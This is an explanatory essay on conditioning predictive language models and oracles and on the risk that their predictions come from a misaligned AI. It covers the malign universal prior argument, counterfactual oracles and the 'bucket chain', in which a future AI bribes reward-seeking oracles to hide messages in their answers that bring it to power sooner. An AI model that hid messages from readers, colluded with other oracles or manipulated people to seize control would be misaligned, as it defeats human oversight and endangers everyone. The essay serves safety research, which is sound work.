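# Conditioning predictive language models and the risk of malign predictions

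## What a predictive language model does when it is given a condition

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It estimates which words are likely to come next in a document, and it can write the rest by picking one and repeating the step. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have discussed an odd use for this ability, in which someone types the title page of an alignment textbook dated 2050, adds "Chapter 1", and lets the model continue.

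If the continuation were a good estimate of what such a book will contain, a reader today would get research that nobody has done yet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar request, for what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, in 2050. The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, written under Hubinger's mentorship, has a similar aim and describes a hypothetical model that simulates an alignment researcher who is better than any human one.

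Conditioning a predictor appealed to people partly because it seemed safer than using an AI that pursues a goal. Such an AI looks for the most effective way to reach its goal, which may be terrible for everyone else, whereas a predictor outputs what is likely. In the essay's example, a model asked for a lot of paperclips writes a story about somebody who buys them at a store. However, the most likely author of a brilliant text from 2050 might be an AI with goals its makers would reject, and the model would then write what that AI would write. Most of the later debate is about this problem.

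### Training on the next word

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model is trained on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has only been pre-trained a base model.

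Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of knowledge. If a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, the model can continue it reliably only if it has learned how multiplication works. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to track what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

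The second stage is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the answers that developers prefer. Before post-training became routine, people got a crude assistant out of a base model by prompting it, without changing the model itself. One prompt from 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful answer became the most likely continuation of the document. The sample conversations were a *condition*, meaning text that the model treats as already observed.

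It is unclear how much a language model still works as a predictor after post-training. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, but they are unsure how complete that account is. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that many post-trained models still behave as predictors, though they are least sure about models trained on human ratings. The theory below fits base models best, but almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one.

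Here, a *predictor* is a system whose outputs are its best estimate of what will be observed next, with no other aim. Hubinger and colleagues explain that such a system therefore makes each output its best guess at that point, and never distorts an early guess to make later ones easier. It would not try to turn the world into a giant computer to improve its predictions, but it could describe an agent doing so if the text it is continuing is about such an agent.

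Some papers, such as *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), call the language model a "simulator" because it can play out many characters and scenes. Others use the word for a party that runs a simulation with the AI inside it. Here, "simulator" has only the second meaning, and the language model is always called the "predictor".

### The camera

A text predictor has no direct contact with the world that the text describes. To reason about this, Hubinger and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI controls the many locks and devices of a vault, where a camera films a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes in the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and choose the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But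 a thief could tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the predicted video would look exactly as it would if the diamond were safe.

To predict the video, the predictor needs some account of things the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues picture this account as a network of variables (is the diamond in the room, is there current in this wire) joined by arrows that mark which depends on which. The predictor fixes the variables it is given, which are the first part of the video and the actions. It then computes how probable each setting of the other variables is and uses those probabilities to predict the second part of the video. If it predicts an image of a diamond because a thief will interfere with the camera, the hidden variables must represent that interference.

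Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects part of it, filters it and splits it into tokens. The model learns to predict the output of this process, so a user can only ask it for, or condition it on, data that the process could produce.

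The comparison with video is imperfect because frames arrive in time order, whereas a training collection mixes documents from many years. The model therefore also has to estimate the hidden date when a text was written or collected, which will matter for the 2050 textbook.

### Reasoning backwards from the condition

When a user supplies a condition, the predictor asks, in effect, what sort of world would have put this text in front of the camera. Hubinger and colleagues call this step back-inference. The model infers which hidden states of the world would best explain the condition, and then predicts what else the camera would pick up if those states held. In symbols, with *w* standing for a possible world:

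P(continuation | condition) = sum over all *w* of P(*w* | condition) × P(continuation | *w*, condition)

Each world contributes to the model's prediction in proportion to how probable it is given the condition. A single answer comes out as if the model had picked one world at random, with likelier worlds picked more often, rather than blending them all.

A model can infer earlier events from a condition about later ones. If someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, then the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on the information the model already has, which makes it hard to predict from outside. Suppose the condition is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area has to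 infer another reason, perhaps an earthquake.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also posted their paper as a series on the Alignment Forum, where a reader objected that this picture seemed extremely strong. The reply was that the network of variables and the back-inference are ways to think about how a predictor might work, and that nobody expected to find either one literally inside a model. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect a real model to reason in a messy way, with this kind of inference as one strategy among several.

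Hubinger and colleagues doubt the rival view that a capable model imitates only the author of a text and doesn't need to represent the wider world, because what people write depends so heavily on what is happening around them. They do expect the model to represent the author's surroundings in more detail than distant events. Their argument is about what good prediction would require, and it leaves open how well any particular model meets that requirement. It seems fairly safe for a news report, but much less so for a textbook from 24 years in the future.

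### Conditioning on a report, never on a fact

A user of the vault's predictor can condition on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "the diamond is there", because the camera does not record the presence of the diamond itself. Hubinger and colleagues call the first kind of condition an *observation conditional*, and it is the only kind a prompt can supply. Similarly, a user can condition on a document in which researchers announce that they have solved alignment. Alignment may be solved in the world that produced the document, but its writers may also be mistaken, joking, lying or writing a novel.

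Hubinger and colleagues ran into a mild form of this with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model continued: "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem." That is a fair prediction of what an article with such a title would have said at the time. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked. Now the text went on to announce a full solution and outline what the report would cover. The second condition moved the prediction towards documents whose authors say they have the answer. Whether it brought out the model's best attempt at an answer, nobody could tell from the text. (The model was post-trained, so this isn't a clean test of a pure predictor either.)

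More observations can narrow the possible explanations. A user might add that the textbook was still online a week later, that it did not first appear on April 1, that reliable newspapers covered it, and that well-known researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. Hubinger and colleagues think that enough observations like these would rule out parody. But these are all still observations, and anyone able to fake the textbook convincingly might be able to fake some of them too.

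### Weighing explanations

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for comparing two explanations of the same observation. The form that suits this subject uses odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation under explanation A ÷ probability of the observation under explanation B)

Suppose that in some town it rains on 20 nights in 100 and a street-cleaning truck wets the road on 2 nights in 100, never on the same night. A resident wakes up to a wet road. Rain and the truck both always wet the road, so the odds are still 10 to 1 for rain. Then the resident notices that the roofs of the parked cars are dry. This happens perhaps one time in 100 after rain, but practically always after the truck. The odds of rain become 10 × 1/100, or 1 to 10, so the truck is now about 91% likely. Although the truck comes less often than rain, it is the more likely explanation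 because dry roofs are so rare after rain.

The chess example in Hubinger and colleagues works the same way. If a model is conditioned on an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, the best explanation is that two exceptional humans played it. If the year is 2022 and the description is otherwise the same, a computer almost certainly played it, because by then computer play was also a possible explanation and fitted the description far better.

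### The real 2050, or somebody's idea of it

A textbook dated 2050 could reach a language model in two main ways. People may have written it in 2050, and data collection may have continued long enough to include it. Or someone may have written it around the time the model was trained and given it a future date, as novelists, forecasters and pranksters do. In the first case, the model tries to predict what a textbook written in 2050 would say. In the second, it predicts a present-day author's idea of such a textbook, which would contain no research from the future.

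Some invented numbers show how the odds depend on the condition. Suppose that, before the date is given, the model gives a document odds of a million to one of coming from the present rather than from 2050. Suppose also that one present-day document in 10,000 looks like a textbook from 2050, while documents that really come from 2050 always do. Adding the date multiplies the odds of the real future by 10,000, which brings them to 1 to 100, so about one answer in a hundred would be an attempt at the real book. If the user adds details so hard to fake that only one present-day document in ten million would have them, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the real future.

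All of this assumes that the model gives texts from the future some probability. Every document in its training data came from the past. If the model has learned to predict only texts written before a fixed date, it gives later texts zero probability, and no detail in the prompt can raise that probability. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect a less sharp cutoff. The training data spans many years, the model cannot know exactly when collection stopped, and developers sometimes train a model further on newer text. Still, their best guess in 2023, based on thin evidence, was that models at the time mostly treated future-dated text as written by present-day authors.

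A third possible source of the text is the user. The internet contains many prompts that people have written for language models, so a sufficiently strange document may look to the model most like one of those. A good prediction of what follows is then more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as an ordinary engineering problem that companies have to solve anyway to sell a useful product.

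Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to make a model predict the real future. Developers could train it on documents in order of date, so that at each step it must predict what came next from earlier documents alone. But this training would include few large jumps in time, and small jumps teach little about predicting decades ahead. Or developers could label every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user can later ask for a page from the Alignment Forum with a 2050 label. The label is itself an observation, and the model may assign some probability to it being wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to never using a false label in training. A false label at the time of use does no harm, provided that the model has learned to predict its training data rather than any text it is given.

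It isn't obvious that predicting the real future is the better choice, and Hubinger and colleagues don't take a side. A user could instead leave out the date and condition only on a full solution to alignment. The model may then predict text from a different present, in which somebody has just found the solution. This avoids the influence of whatever AI systems may exist in 2050, but it also limits what the user can get, since the model will not produce work that it predicts nobody alive could do. A complete solution appearing now is also so improbable that the model may favor a stranger explanation for it, such as an AI that has already deceived the people who published it.

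## The original argument about ideal predictors, from 2016

The idea that a strange explanation could outweigh the ordinary one is older than large language models. In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, published a blog post about an ideal predictor, a mathematical recipe for learning any pattern that a computer could produce. Although nobody can build such a predictor, Christiano argued that intelligent beings in another universe might control its predictions about important matters, and that they would keep it accurate for as long as that suited them. Much of the later reasoning about language models is similar but doesn't assume another universe.

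### Programs as hypotheses

The method goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a critical account of it. The data is a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could output such a sequence. Before any data arrives, each program has a weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights make up the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. The method predicts the next digit by discarding every program that has got a digit wrong and taking a weighted vote among the rest.

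Suppose only three programs exist, with invented lengths. A 3-bit program outputs 1 forever, a 5-bit program repeats 01 forever, and an 8-bit program outputs 01 twice and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. If the data so far is 0101, the 3-bit program is ruled out, despite having the largest initial weight. The other two fit the data, but the 5-bit program outputs 0 next and the 8-bit program outputs 1. The 5-bit program has eight times the weight, so the prediction is 8/9 (about 89%) for 0 and 1/9 for 1.

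The real recipe does this with every program at once, including programs that output probabilities instead of fixed digits. Each prediction is scored by its log loss, which is one bit if the prediction gave the digit that actually comes a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and ten bits for 1/1024. Sterkenburg proves that, however long the sequence runs, the total loss of a weighted vote of this kind is at most L bits more than that of any single program of length L.

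No computer can carry out the recipe, though. Sterkenburg traces the reason to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that, at each step, computes the predictor's forecast and outputs a digit that the forecast gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So no program can learn every computable pattern.

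Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. The usual response is that their predictions converge as data comes in. These priors are also uncomputable, which is usually handled by approximating them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the two responses conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

### How agents get into the vote

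*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out Christiano's argument step by step. It starts from the fact that the universal prior favors shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the keyboard. This program may be shorter, because the beginning of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the room. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

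The third program can be very short. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a simple rule decides which cells in a grid are "alive" at the next step, and this is enough to produce complex behaviour. If such a universe runs long enough, living things may evolve in it, some of them with goals, and the ones that seek influence will tend to spread. Eventually they work out the laws of their universe and notice that these laws are simple. They can then conclude that anyone who predicts with a universal prior gives weight to a program that contains them.

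A program that simulates a universe must also specify where to read off the output, so agents in that universe can control the output if they control that place. In Xu's example, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. That program is far too long to have much weight in the prior, but the agents can look for the places in their own universe that take the fewest bits to specify, and write to several of them at once.

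In Christiano's version, the agents then search other universes for places where somebody relies on a universal prior for an important decision. They pick one at random, work out what data that user will see, and write out that data. If they happen to have picked our user, their program fits all of the user's data and is not ruled out. They keep writing the correct data until the user asks about something they care about, and then they write whatever serves them. Xu gives the admittedly contrived example of a user who asks which program to write and run next, where the agents could answer with a program that contains themselves.

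Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch isn't written into the program. The program contains only some laws of physics, a starting state and a place to read from. The agents who emerge inside it decide to predict well first and mislead later, and their decision adds nothing to its length. The 8-bit program above, by contrast, needs three bits for its change of pattern.

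### Counting the bits

Whether this matters depends on which hypothesis is the shorter program. The natural hypothesis must describe our universe and then point to the sensor that records the data. The agents' hypothesis must describe their universe and point to the place where they write. It also needs extra bits to account for how unlikely they were to pick our data stream out of all the ones they could have picked.

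natural hypothesis: U (our universe) + S (pointer to the sensor)

agents' hypothesis: V (their universe) + O (pointer to their output) + T (chance of picking our data)

odds in favour of the agents = 2^((U + S) − (V + O + T))

If the agents' total is ten bits shorter, the odds are about a thousand to one in their favour, and they control the prediction. T is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that they would pick our data stream, so a one-in-a-million chance makes T about 20 bits.

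Xu estimates V + O from the Game of Life. People who compete to write the shortest code have reduced the rule to between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses, without claiming expertise, that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8 bytes, and allows 2 bytes for reading one cell at long intervals. With the 6-byte version of the rule, the total is about 16 bytes. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

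T is the difficult term. If the agents had no preference among data streams and picked each one as often as the universal prior would, T would equal U + S and they would lose by V + O bits. Their advantage is that they ignore lifeless universes, unimportant decisions, and users whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe little weight. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough, and that somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior. Together these save the agents 30 to 40 bits.

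That isn't enough on Xu's own figures, because V + O is at least 80 bits. The agents win only if the saving is much larger. Xu also estimates that it may take a million bytes to single out an important decision that somebody makes with one particular version of the prior. If the agents could skip all those bytes by looking only for such decisions, they would win easily. But Xu concedes that the reasoning behind this estimate may run in the wrong order, and nobody has a way to measure the number.

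### Objections

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut six arguments that a system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including Christiano's. (They note that Christiano considers his argument possibly rather than probably correct for the AI systems people will actually build.) They accept that the agents' hypothesis is coherent but deny that it is simple. If the agents pick their targets at random from the important and exploitable data streams, then another program can pick from those streams directly, without any agents. Its description length also includes T, but has only the length of a definition of "important and exploitable" in place of V + O. The agents' hypothesis is simpler only if a few lines of physics are a shorter route to that definition than stating it outright. Cohen and Hutter find this very implausible,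 partly because intelligence alone does not lead a civilization to such a scheme. The agents must also be undeterred by the resources it takes and by never being able to check whether it worked.

Cohen and Hutter also think Christiano made a mistake early in his argument. He observed that the natural hypothesis spends many bits on locating one sensor in a huge universe, and thought this left room for a competitor to do better. But agents who imitate the sensor's data have to specify the same location, so both hypotheses spend those bits. In the notation above, T includes S. This objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means the agents' only remaining advantage is the bits they save by being selective about which locations to imitate.

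Another difficulty is that the agents can't observe the program's output. Nothing in their universe depends on where the program reads, so they have to guess the location and never find out whether they guessed well. The reply is that they only need to beat programs that predict the same data equally well, and those programs also have to read from some awkward place. Xu gives the same reply to the worry that the agents may be unable to reach the simplest places to read.

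The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in 2024, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anybody who does. At most they can find people who use some computable substitute. Anyone who designs a substitute for practical use will favour fast programs, and the agents' program is extremely slow because it simulates a whole universe. So the agents don't influence any of the priors that they can reason about.

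A commenter answered that manipulation does not require simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts without building a copy of it. The commenter also thought it reasonable to treat the agents' approximation as exact. In reply, nostalgebraist compared this to ignoring the thin layer of air around an aircraft wing, even though that layer changes how the whole wing behaves. Neither side had a formal model, so it remains open whether the approximation is harmless.

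Sterkenburg's proof limits the vote's total loss but not when that loss occurs, so the agents could still mislead the user at an important moment. If they keep misleading the user, their program keeps losing weight until the natural one takes over. But suppose that, after all the data so far, the agents' program outweighs the natural one by a trillion to one, or 40 bits. The vote can then lose about 40 more bits than the natural program would, which allows four predictions that each give the truth a chance of one in a thousand. One of those is enough for the agents if it decides which AI somebody builds.

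### A former sceptic

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains why the argument looks better than it did at first. Wyeth used to think that the universal prior weighs hypotheses correctly, so if it gave substantial weight to agents in another universe, people should too, and there would be no attack. Conversations with other researchers at a conference changed Wyeth's mind. People have information that the prior lacks, namely that whatever makes predictions about our universe is a physical thing inside it, such as a brain or a computer. The universal prior has no built-in preference for data that reaches a predictor over data from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust.

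The natural hypothesis has to use bits to point to a machine that somebody uses to make decisions. The agents care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis needs few extra bits for this. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether the laws of the agents' universe take more bits to write down than a pointer to our planet. Wyeth doesn't know, but expects that the pointer can't take many more bits than the laws. The laws produce a universe full of intelligent life, so anyone who has them can describe "intelligence" in few bits, and that description makes it easy to point to our planet.

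Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, in which the other universe has the same physics as ours but a different starting state. Its inhabitants build a trillion physical copies of our planet and plan to interfere with them at crucial moments. The program that reads from one of these copies is about as long as the program that reads from the real planet, so the trillion copies together outweigh the original.

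The argument still depends on many assumptions about the other universe. It must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly soon, because specifying a very late moment may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must have huge computing resources and care a great deal about universes they will never see. If several such civilizations exist, they may have to coordinate. Our own universe must also be computable. Wyeth thinks that even if all this holds, the agents do not start with a large advantage, and they lose weight with every important moment at which nobody interferes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and is unsure whether the question has any bearing on alignment.

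### What survives without the universal prior

The scenario involving another universe depends almost entirely on the rule that running time doesn't count against a hypothesis. A trained neural network does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it can't simulate a universe for billions of years until life appears. It also doesn't explicitly weight each hypothesis by 2^(−length), so the bit counts above don't apply to it.

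In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the universal prior is a distraction and that the argument needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what agents elsewhere would want. The AI would reason about these agents in general terms, as people reason about the economy, without having to simulate them. Kosoy thinks any powerful AI, including a neural network, needs the preference for simplicity. Xu reports that Christiano also applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) drops the universal prior. This restatement leads to the idea of anthropic capture, in which an AI comes to think it is probably inside somebody's simulation.

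In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one reader proposed a middle case, a predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and said that it keeps a similar bound on its errors. Another replied that the time limit would rule out our own universe as a hypothesis. The search would then settle on whatever program predicted well, perhaps another predictor with its own goals, and the error bound would not stop that program from waiting for the right moment to give a false answer. A learned model has much the same problem, because its training data can't distinguish between two hypotheses that agree on all of that data, however sharply they disagree about a case that comes up only once.

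For a language model, the comparison also shifts in the manipulator's favour. A misaligned AI that writes text for the internet is in the same universe and on the same planet as other authors, and its text reaches the model through the same camera. V and O therefore don't count against a hypothesis that includes such an AI. The hypothesis is penalised only for how unlikely it is that the AI exists and would produce the text in the condition.

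## Oracles and messages from a future misaligned AI, 2017 to 2019

Some of the people who discussed Christiano's argument were also working on the more practical problem of how to safely use an oracle, their name for a very capable AI that only answers questions. In 2019, a contest for good questions to ask an oracle led to a simpler version of the worry about malign predictions. In this version, instead of living in another universe, the hostile author was an AI that people on Earth might build within the period the oracle was predicting.

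### An answer that nobody reads

Even an oracle with no other contact with the world can do damage, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately considers a worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that seeks as much reward as possible. The paper assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually get the oracle released, which earns the maximum reward, so the oracle would always give that answer. If its owners always switched it off and never read its answers, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to be useful.

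Each time their *counterfactual oracle* answers, there is a small random chance of an *erasure event*, in which case nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer.

reward after an erasure = accuracy score of the answer

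reward with no erasure = 0

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, for example into releasing it. People read its answer only when there is no erasure, and then its reward is zero whatever they do. After an erasure it does get a reward, but nobody reads the answer, so the wording can't change the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by being accurate about the world in which its answer goes unread.

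The world in which nobody reads the prediction can differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies and gave it feedback only when its predictions were erased unread. When people did read a prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, so the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were read.

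An oracle that learned from the answers people read would have a different problem, which is that its predictions could be self-fulfilling. For the same company it would settle on 10.5, because predicting a profit of 10.5 produces a profit of 10.5. With a more complicated question, nobody could tell in advance which self-fulfilling prediction it would settle on. The counterfactual oracle's answer is at least easy to interpret.

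Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it didn't. A plain predictor can do the same job if its data contains a special message after each erasure. For every later question, the predictor estimates what it will observe next, given that this message has appeared. Erasure then becomes a condition on the prediction, and researchers later proposed putting similar conditions into prompts for language models.

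The design requires automated scoring that is impossible to tamper with and an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question. Somebody must also find out the answer to the question after an erasure. For example, the oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if people would test the treatment after an erasure.

Evan Hubinger, who later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubted the second requirement. Hubinger thought that most goal-seeking systems produced by training would care about more than the erasure case. Christiano likewise objected that a trained model might manipulate even if manipulation earned no reward, because training might select a model with some other aim. This objection is about how to obtain such an oracle, while the next applies even if the oracle works exactly as designed.

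### A message from next week

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. The rules allowed counterfactual oracles and *low-bandwidth oracles*, which must choose their answer from a short list. Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, gave the prize for counterfactual oracles to Wei Dai, and noted that the best suggestions used the oracle to find out what humans would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

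In one entry, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum during some future period. If the prediction was erased, people would write their posts as usual, and software would compare them with the prediction. If it was not, researchers would have the posts before anyone had written them. Hubinger and colleagues made nearly the same request of a language model four years later. Another participant asked what would happen if an AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate the readers. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety team instead.

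An entry by a user called cousin_it was more general. People commit in advance that if an erasure happens, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. They then ask the oracle to predict that message. An erasure almost never happens, so they can read the prediction immediately and get information from a week ahead. The message could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

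The same entry included a warning that became the main objection. During the week after an erasure, somebody might build a misaligned AI that takes control. The AI could then decide what the message to the past contains. An accurate oracle would predict that message, and people in the world without the erasure would read it. If the message were persuasive enough, they might follow instructions that bring the same AI to power a week early. cousin_it pointed out that the oracles would only be passing on what a hostile AI had written, without being hostile themselves.

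The agents in Christiano's argument competed with the natural hypothesis, so a better prior would eliminate them. In cousin_it's case, the misaligned AI is part of the natural hypothesis. It doesn't have to guess where to write, because people have asked for a message and announced where it will go. Improving the predictor doesn't remove the threat, because a better one reproduces the AI's message more accurately.

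The danger depends on how likely such an AI is within the period. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in a thousand each week. A message from a week ahead then has a one in a thousand chance of coming from the AI, so at worst it roughly doubles that week's risk. But people would be tempted to look further ahead by having each week's message include the oracle's prediction for the following week. A message relayed this way from ten years ahead would have about a 41% chance of coming from after the AI's takeover, so reading it would expose people to ten years of risk in one day.

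### Why the AI would bother

These figures are based on the assumption that the AI would choose to write a manipulative message, and Wei Dai pointed out that this isn't obvious. The AI exists in a world where the erasure happened and nobody reads the oracle's answer, so it gains nothing there by writing the message. If writing it means giving something up, the AI has to make that sacrifice for the sake of a world in which the erasure never happened.

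Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, had described a choice of this kind. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega asks for the money. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

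0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. If only the effects that an act can still cause matter, you should keep the $100. If you should follow whatever policy would have been best before the toss, you should pay.

In the oracle case, the erasure draw replaces the coin and the oracle replaces Omega. The AI is always in the losing outcome, after an erasure, and it gives up whatever resources it takes to write the message. The prize is power in the world where people read the oracle's answer. The odds are much better for the AI than in Nesov's example. If erasures happen once in a thousand questions, the other outcome is 999 times as likely, so an AI that follows the policy that is best when judged before the draw would give up almost anything it had to write the message.

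An AI that counts only the effects it can still cause would not write such a message unless it had some other reason to. Wei Dai's point therefore makes an attack less likely by an unknown factor. It is not much of a safeguard, though, because nobody asking an oracle in 2019 could know how the first powerful misaligned AI would make such decisions.

### The bucket chain

Armstrong then analysed what happens with several oracles, and called the result a *bucket chain*. In this version, the future AI offers the oracle a reward for writing the message instead of writing the message itself.

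Suppose a misaligned AI will arise on day 30. On day 29, people ask an oracle to predict some quantity two days ahead. After an erasure, the AI would be in control when the answer was scored. It could set the quantity to whatever the oracle had predicted, or give the oracle the maximum reward. In return, the oracle's answer must contain a message, perhaps hidden in the last digits of a number, that leads its readers to start a misaligned AI before day 30. A reward-seeking oracle has good reason to accept, since the hidden message doesn't lower its reward.

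If people act on the answer, a misaligned AI will exist on day 29. On day 28, somebody had asked another oracle for a prediction two days ahead. Those two days now include an AI that can offer the same deal, so the oracle's answer brings the AI's arrival forward to day 28. The same argument applies to the oracle of day 27 and every earlier one. No oracle predicts more than two days ahead, but together they carry the AI's influence back as far as there have been oracles.

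The chain works because each oracle has its own erasure draw. The oracle of day 28 gets its reward only if nobody reads its answer, but in that world people still read the answer from day 29. Each AI in the chain must also have enough time to take control before the answer is scored, and be willing to give up resources for an advantage in a world that isn't its own. The oracles need no unusual decision theory, since they only have to predict what will happen after their own erasure and choose the answer with the highest reward.

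Armstrong first argued that a chain could only hasten a misaligned AI that was coming anyway. A reader then asked whether two oracles might produce one by themselves. If each expected the other to reason the same way, then even without communicating, each could put into its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. Armstrong accepted this, credited cousin_it with the reminder, and added a warning to the analysis. Building only one oracle would not rule out this outcome, because that oracle might not be sure it was the only one.

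The bargain with the oracle requires an oracle that seeks reward, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to a pure predictor. The part about the relayed message still applies, because it requires only accurate predictions and people who keep consulting them.

### Proposed repairs

Armstrong's most direct fix was to change the erasure condition. Each oracle would predict the world in which nobody reads its answer or the answer of any other oracle that reports during its prediction period. The day 28 oracle's prediction could then no longer depend on people reading the day 29 oracle's answer, which would break the chain. Armstrong and O'Rourke had noticed part of this problem in 2017, when they warned against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

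However, somebody has to list all the oracles, including those that other organisations run, and link their erasures. If ten oracles each had a separate one-in-a-hundred draw, all ten erasures would coincide once in 10^20 rounds, so the oracles would never get any feedback. A single shared draw keeps the rate at one in a hundred, but all the owners have to agree to use it.

Pausing after an erasure is a simpler way to get much the same result. Whenever an oracle with a prediction period of N days has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days. These pauses are rare, and the contest participants suggested insurance to compensate customers for them. But since the oracle always predicts as if an erasure had occurred, every answer it gives describes a world without other oracles. cousin_it agreed that this stops the relay and called it a big improvement. It still depends on everyone who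 runs an oracle taking part.

Neither repair helps against an AI that arises during the period without any oracle's help, because its message has to travel back only one step. cousin_it added that such an AI is more likely to arise if people come to rely on oracles for AI safety work, because the oracle predicts the world after an erasure, in which they would have lost their best tool.

Shorter prediction periods reduce this risk. Armstrong suggested predicting only a few minutes ahead, so that an AI would have to arise, take control of the world and reward the oracle almost immediately. On the invented figure above, an hour carries about 1/168 of a week's risk. But predictions an hour ahead are of little use to researchers who want next year's papers. cousin_it also thought that people would be tempted to extend the limit, and that a promise to use short periods protects today's users only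 if people still keep it later.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of possible answers makes it harder to send a persuasive message. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of an oracle that can say only yes or no. But several oracles together may get around this limit. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer could together send a dangerous message, unless their owners can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

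A basic low-bandwidth oracle also gets its reward after people have read the answer, so a future AI can still influence the oracle's choice. Suppose people ask which of several plans will turn out best, and one plan would stop a misaligned AI that is about to appear. The oracle would recommend a different plan, because the AI would then survive and give it the maximum reward.

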